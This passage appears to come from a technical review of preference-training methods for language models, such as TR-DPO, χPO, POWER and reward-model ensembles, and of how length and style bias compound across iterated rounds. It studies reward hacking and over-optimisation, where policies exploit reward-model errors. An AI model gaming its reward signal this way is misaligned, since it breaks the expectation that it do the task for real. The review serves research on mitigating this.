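The reward model relied much less on style but became no better at recognising quality, since its accuracy on answers in the same style fell slightly. The benchmark also supplied the target for the weights, so the improvement on it is partly a result of the method's design. On a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points. The same weights also reduced the bias in models of 2 and 27 billion parameters without being recalculated. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy with any of these reward models, so their effect on answer length is unknown.

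They describe filtering as the industry's usual approach, and cite a project that kept 26 million of 40 million preference pairs and produced reward models unusually resistant to length and formatting bias. Open training recipes from 2025 and 2026 share no common method. For example, the developers of Olmo 3 controlled for length in the data, while those of Limite 1B changed the loss.

### Whether the methods would hold up in a loop

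Small errors in a correction can add up when each round's policy becomes the next reference model. In the idealised arithmetic, with answers that vary by 50 tokens and β at 0.1, setting α too low by 0.001 adds 25 tokens per round, and setting it too high by the same amount removes 25. A penalty that looks fine after one round could therefore be far off after eight. BA-DPO might only slow the growth, because it leaves about half of the lengthening in place and each new reference model would include what earlier rounds added. Ties would need replacing as the policy's answers moved outside the range of lengths the ties cover.

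Only the length penalty has been tested directly in a loop, where it kept answers from growing over three rounds. Other loops used different corrections, either penalising length in the labels or using AIPO's modified loss.

| Method | What developers need in advance | Main tests | Several rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | The size of the penalty per token | Dialogue, summaries and general instructions; 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | Yes, three |
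| SimPO | A target margin | General instructions; 7 to 9 billion parameters | No |
| BA-DPO | A rule for detecting the feature | Human votes on length and formatting, simulated votes on names; 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | No |
| Tie training | Pairs of equal quality that differ in the feature | Artificial data and invented hotel comparisons | No |
| Selective tie learning | A way to change the feature but not the quality | Simple models, neural networks and language models | No |
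| Reweighting pairs | A benchmark that separates style from quality | Reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters | No |

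## Which remedies limit the drift without naming a feature in advance?

A length penalty can't stop a policy from drifting towards bullet points or flattery. Other remedies make the policy more conservative about unfamiliar answers of any kind, by changing the reference model, penalising departures from the data more heavily or improving the labels. Several come with proofs, but the proofs rest on assumptions that preference training often violates, and most of the experiments ran for only one round.

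### Updating the reference model during training

Ordinary DPO keeps one reference model throughout. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, change it while the policy trains on a fixed set of pairs. Their soft update moves the reference's parameters part of the way towards the policy's after every training step:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

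Trust-region DPO (TR-DPO) has two versions and is named after optimisation methods that search only within a limited range of the latest solution. The hard-update version replaces the reference model with a copy of the policy every τ steps.

The argument for updating the reference model starts from DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both answers in a pair. As training separates the two answers, the pair's weight in the gradient falls and the loss surface flattens. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this makes it hard for a model to recover once both probabilities have begun to fall. A hard update replaces the reference with the current policy, which resets every implicit reward to zero. If β is 0.05 and the policy has widened the log-probability gap in a pair by 20, the pair's weight is 0.27, and the update returns it to 0.5.

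This explanation is probably incomplete. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that a smaller β also keeps the weights near one half, yet ordinary DPO got worse when they made β small. Their plots also show that the average weight in ordinary DPO stays between about 0.43 and 0.5. At 0.43, the factor that controls the flattening, σ(1 − σ), is still 0.245, and its maximum is 0.25, although some pairs could have weights much lower than the average.

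TR-DPO's effect on unfamiliar answers is clearer. In a toy test, a small network that could output nine sequences was trained on one preference pair. Over 100 runs, DPO moved some probability to the seven sequences outside the pair, whereas TR-DPO raised the probability of the chosen sequence and lowered that of those seven. In dialogue training with Pythia 2.8B, both the chosen and the rejected answers kept more probability under TR-DPO than under DPO at the same KL divergence.

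The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B.

| | DPO | Soft update | Hard update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, length-controlled | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Base model, raw | 15.5% | 23.9% | 25.7% |
| Instruct model, length-controlled | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Instruct model, raw | 37.9% | 46.8% | 47.2% |

The gain for the base model is large, but these values of α and τ were the best of those tried on the same benchmark. For the instruct model, the raw rate rose by about 9 points and the length-controlled rate by about 3, which suggests that the answers also got longer. Across three Pythia model sizes and two tasks, TR-DPO beat DPO in 8 of 12 comparisons and lost the other 4.

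Gorbatovski and colleagues found that TR-DPO's dialogue answers were generally shorter than DPO's at a comparable KL divergence, though in one setting they were longer because the model repeated words. TR-DPO also moves further from the starting model at a given β, so a developer who switches methods without raising β may see less of a reduction in length.

The best update schedule varied a good deal. On the dialogue data, τ = 512 worked well, with just two updates in the whole run, while τ = 64 lost to DPO by 51 per cent to 30. For Llama, the best τ was 32, and values below 16 made training unstable. Soft updates can very quickly erase the starting model's contribution to the reference. With α at 0.6, only 1 per cent of an old reference remains after five steps, so the policy is kept close to where it began mainly by the learning rate and the number of steps.

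### Merging past policies into the reference

According to *TPMM-DPO*, the moving reference in iterated training passes errors from round to round. The paper's remedy is to build each new reference as a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far. The method learns weights that make the merged model favour the chosen answers in the preference pairs, with an added term that discourages putting all the weight on one policy.

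The experiment ran three rounds with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A fixed reward model labelled new answers, and the experimenters then reversed a share of the labels at random. The figures are win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano. The first round is the same for both methods because there is nothing to merge yet.

| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Latest policy as reference: round 2 | Round 3 | Merged reference: round 2 | Round 3 |
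|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 58.9% |

Ordinary iterated DPO improved in every round when no labels were reversed, so replacing the reference caused the decline only in combination with label errors. The merged reference also helped without reversed labels, which means it does more than filter out noise. Learning the weights mattered, since with 10 per cent of labels reversed, a plain average of the policies reached only 63.7 per cent in the third round.

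Randomly flipping labels doesn't test the effect of a consistent bias. In the earlier hypothetical example, a bias toward longer answers adds 25 tokens per round when the latest policy becomes the reference. Merging models with equal weights would slow this growth but not stop it, assuming that averaging parameters also averages log-probabilities, which is only roughly true.

| Total shift in mean length (tokens) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
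|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Equal merge of all policies so far | 25 | 38 | 46 | 52 | 68 |
| Latest policy as reference | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 200 |

Learned weights might slow the drift less, because they favour whichever past policy best separates chosen from rejected answers. If the labels reward length, that policy is likely to be a recent one.

TR-DPO gains from a moving reference and *TPMM-DPO* warns against one, but they mostly deal with different cases. TR-DPO's labels are fixed throughout training, so a drifting policy can't change its own targets. When training runs in a loop, the policy writes the answers to be compared in the next round, and each round brings new label errors. The two results would conflict only where the fixed labels favour a spurious feature. Each reset of the reference would then let the policy move further towards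 that feature, and the Llama instruct model's higher raw win rates may be a sign of this.

### Charging more for leaving the data

A different approach keeps the reference and strengthens the penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is too weak a measure of how far the policy has gone beyond its data. They use a coverage coefficient:

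$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

If the reference model wrote the answers in the data, a high coverage coefficient means the policy often writes answers that are rare in the data. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so extreme ratios raise it much less. In the earlier three-answer example, where A beat B and nobody compared C, policy P mostly writes C and policy Q mostly writes A. P's KL divergence is about 6 times Q's, but its coverage coefficient is about 40 times Q's (81 compared with 2).

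Huang and colleagues therefore add a χ² (chi-squared) penalty, which grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, and keep the KL penalty beside it. The resulting method, χPO, replaces the logarithm in DPO's implicit reward with another function:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z$$

It also caps the gap between the two rewards. For ratios well above 1, the reward grows roughly in proportion to the ratio, so a given error in the reward raises an answer's probability far less. Suppose β is 0.1, one answer keeps its reference probability, and another has a reward 0.5 higher. The second answer becomes 4.5 times as probable as under the reference model, instead of 148 times. If a reward model overrates C by 1.0 in the three-answer example, the best policy produces C about 10 per cent of the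 time, instead of more than 99 per cent.

The new function also separates some policies that DPO scores equally. Suppose two policies both make B a thousand times rarer than A, but one answers C 90 per cent of the time and the other answers A 99 per cent of the time. Both have a DPO loss of 0.41. Their χPO losses are 0.40 and 0.34, because φ lowers the loss when the chosen answer is more probable, as well as when the ratio of A to B is higher. This is a fairly weak preference for the safer policy, and the loss still doesn't include the probability of C.

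Huang and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for χPO than DPO has. The number of comparisons χPO needs to match a good policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. For methods without χPO's caution, the number depends on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent. The proof assumes that the reference model wrote both answers in every pair and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. They also prove that no method can achieve the same guarantee when preferences can form cycles.

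### Imitating the chosen answers

A simpler form of caution, which AIPO also uses, adds a supervised term to the loss that trains the policy to imitate the chosen answers. With DPO, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

This term acts directly on likelihood displacement because it penalises the policy for lowering the chosen answer's probability. In the three-answer example, the penalty is 2.3λ lower for the policy that writes A 99 per cent of the time than for the one that writes it 10 per cent of the time.

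Earlier researchers proved that such a term protects against over-optimisation, but only when the set of policies is convex, which roughly means that if the network can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them. Language models don't meet this condition, and Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee fails without it.

In a loop, the imitation term only anchors the policy to whatever the labeller chose most recently, so if those answers are too long, it pulls the policy towards them. Mixing in the original human pairs, as Chen and colleagues did, keeps part of the anchor fixed. XPO instead subtracts the imitation term so that the policy tries more unusual answers, which can be useful when a reliable labeller will check them.

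### Answers that the data barely cover

Even an answer that people did compare can mislead the policy if they compared it only once or twice, because it may have won or lost by chance. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, distinguish two types of reward hacking that can result. In Type I, a poor answer wins by chance and the policy starts to produce it. In Type II, a good answer loses by chance and a policy that used to produce it stops.

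For Type I, they construct a case with three answers in which more than half the data cover the best one. A poor answer whose true reward is lower by 1 still wins a single comparison 27 per cent of the time. They prove that in this case DPO, SimPO and, for β up to one third, χPO have at least about a 10 per cent chance of losing over 0.15 of reward on a scale from 0 to 1. This can happen even when the KL divergence from the reference model is modest. The result doesn't contradict the guarantee for χPO, because the data in this case need not come from the reference model.

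Their remedy for Type I, POWER, looks for a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward that still fits the labels. It also replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy term, which favours policies that spread their probability over many answers. In practice, the method maximises

$$\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[A_w - A_l + \frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\Big]\Big) + \eta\beta A_w$$

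As in SimPO, A_w and A_l are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected answers, and η sets the strength of the last term. The formula is close to SimPO with an imitation term added. The theory allows other weights, but Rashidinejad and Tian weight each answer by one over its length, partly to discourage long answers. The version they tested therefore names a feature, length, in advance, and its results can't show how well the general idea would work without that choice.

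They prove that POWER can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even when other models wrote the answers. But POWER fails on their Type II example, so they also let the labels change during training. Each label starts at 1 and moves a little towards a value at which the pair would no longer change the policy. In the theory, the policy ends up matching the labellers' votes on pairs that appear often and stays near the initial model's preference on rare ones.

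Real datasets often contain each pair only once, which leaves nothing to count. The implementation instead moves the label ℓ towards p_θ, the policy's own predicted chance that the chosen answer wins:

$$\ell \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\ell + \gamma\,p_\theta$$

With γ at 0.1 and a prediction of 60 per cent, a label of 1 becomes 0.96. (The published pseudocode starts the labels at 0, which would reverse every pair, so 1 is evidently the intended value.) The training target now contains the model's own estimate, which is bootstrapping in the Q-learning sense within a single round. Here it limits the drift, because a label that the model's predictions keep contradicting gradually has less effect on training. But it would also weaken correct labels when the model is confidently wrong.

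Rashidinejad and Tian compared the methods on Llama 3 8B. In two settings, they started from a model they had fine-tuned themselves and used answers written by other models. In the other two, the instruct model wrote its own answers and a separate reward model ranked them. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. POWER-DL is POWER with the changing labels.

| | Others' answers, 7,000 pairs | Own answers, same prompts | Others' answers, 61,000 pairs | Own answers, same prompts |
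|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| DPO with imitation | 18.3% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.3% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 43.2% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

χPO did much worse than DPO on other models' answers and slightly better on the policy's own. That fits the assumption behind its guarantee, though the starting models differed as well. The imitation term lowered the win rate in three of the four settings, but it helped elsewhere. In the first setting, the starting model solved 37 per cent of the GSM8K mathematics problems, DPO cut this to 33 per cent, and DPO with imitation raised it to 42.

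POWER-DL came first in every column. In a separate test, it also kept improving over three rounds, from 41.4 to 43.5 and then 46.6 per cent, while ordinary iterated DPO levelled off at 42.4. But a method that divides by length can still produce wordy answers. When asked how many horses appear in a riddle about two racehorses, the χPO model gave the number in one sentence. The POWER-DL model, in an answer that Rashidinejad and Tian present as deeper reasoning, took five sentences to conclude that there could be anywhere from two to many.

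### Using several reward models

When separate reward models score the answers, disagreement among them can reveal an unfamiliar answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance.

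| Scores from the five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

In the second row of this invented example, one model badly overrates the answer. Averaging the scores hides that error, but the other two rules remove any incentive to write the answer.

Coste and colleagues treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as true quality and reversed a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement between people. They first tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With n as large as 12,500, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when some labels were reversed. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 30 per cent with correct labels and 75 per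 cent when a quarter were reversed.

With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but removed it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, removing it took a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

All five reward models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same comparisons, so they may make the same mistake on an unfamiliar answer. If the labels favour longer answers, all five would learn that bias. None of the three rules can detect an error on which the models agree. Coste and colleagues also kept the reward models fixed and didn't test DPO. An ensemble could label the pairs in an iterated loop, but their experiments don't show how well that would work.

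### Teaching the policy a reward model's judgements

Separate reward models tend to score ordinary chat answers more accurately than the implicit reward does, so a developer can train one first and use its scores to train the policy. Reward distillation trains the policy so that the gap between its implicit rewards for two answers matches the gap between the reward model's scores, by minimising the squared difference between the two gaps.

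Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, pass on probabilities instead. If the reward model gives the chosen answer a chance p̂ of winning, the training target is

$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

When α is 1, this is ordinary DPO. When α is 0.5 and p̂ is 0.7, the target is 0.85, and the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1.73, whereas ordinary DPO's loss keeps falling as the difference grows. The change removes one source of drift but doesn't directly constrain answers that nobody compared.

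The method came from trying to explain why iterated DPO usually beats a single round on the same preference pairs, even when its reward model learned only from those pairs and so adds no new human information. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to the separate reward model. In their tests, this model matched the true preference probabilities more closely than the implicit reward did, and was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 generated answers. It also resisted bad labels. When they reversed labels at random, the implicit reward could memorise all of them, while the separate model, built on the same network, fitted them no better than chance.

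Pythia 2.8B was trained on dialogue, and a larger reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. Each figure is the average of two win rates, one against the starting model's answers and one against the chosen answers in the dataset.

| | No labels reversed | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Reward distillation | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% |
| Preference distillation | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
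| Iterated DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | 40.9% | 19.3% |
| Iterated DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | 44.2% | 12.8% |
| Iterated DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

Zhang and colleagues describe preference distillation as comparable to iterated DPO. With no reversed labels, it closed about half of the gap between DPO and the third round of iterated DPO, and training took 1.55 hours compared with 2.67 for iterated DPO. With reversed labels, it beat iterated DPO. On Llama 3 8B, its gain over DPO was small, with a length-controlled win rate of 19.3 per cent against 18.2. TR-DPO reached about 27 per cent with the same training data.

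The last column also shows that an unreliable labeller can make the policy worse with every round. With 30 per cent of the labels reversed, each round still improved on the one before, presumably because the reward model averaged out most of the errors. With 45 per cent reversed, the policy was worse than its starting model after one round and deteriorated further in the next two. These random errors damaged the labeller itself, which could then repeat the same mistakes in every round, whereas in *TPMM-DPO* the errors entered after the labeller had judged each new pair.

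The theory behind preference distillation is weaker than the experiments. Zhang and colleagues prove that exact preference probabilities give a less noisy training signal than single labels. With a learned reward model, their bound adds a term for that model's errors, so they can't guarantee an improvement in general.

### Reweighting old comparisons for the new policy

A reward model can also adapt to a changing policy without new labels, through a standard statistical technique called importance weighting. Each old pair counts in proportion to how much more likely the current policy is to write its two answers than μ, the model that originally wrote them:

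$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)\,\mu(y_l\mid x)}$$

Retraining with these weights fits the reward model more closely to the kind of answer the policy now writes. If the pairs come from the earlier labellers, who like extra length only up to 250 tokens, and the reward model can fit only a straight line, giving more weight to long answers flattens that line, so the policy gains less reward for writing past 250 tokens.

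Reweighting leaves less effective data as the policy drifts, and the loss is rapid. Suppose answer lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens and the policy changes only the average length. After a shift of 25 tokens, 60,000 weighted pairs provide about as much information as 36,000 unweighted ones. After a shift of 100 tokens, they provide about as much as 20. Reweighting can therefore correct a reward model for modest drift, but it adds no information about answers that nobody compared.

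### Guarantees and tests over several rounds

The proofs for χPO and POWER assume a fixed dataset, so they don't cover a loop in which the policy's errors influence the next dataset. They also assume that the labellers' reward is the true one, so if labellers share a preference for longer answers, length counts as quality.

| Method | What researchers have proved | Most rounds in the tests described |
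|---|---|---|
| TR-DPO | No guarantee of quality | One |
| Merged reference | No guarantee of quality | Three |
| χPO | Competes with well-covered policies if the reference model wrote the pairs | One |
| DPO with imitation | A similar result, but only for convex sets of policies | One |
| POWER-DL | POWER competes with well-covered policies; the changing labels have a proof only for a simplified model | Three |
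| Reward-model ensembles | No guarantee of quality | One |
| Preference distillation | A bound that depends on the reward model's accuracy | One |

Both three-round experiments used a fixed reward model to label new answers, and both reported win rates but not the length of the answers in each round. They show that performance can keep rising for three rounds, but they don't show whether a consistent bias was also growing.
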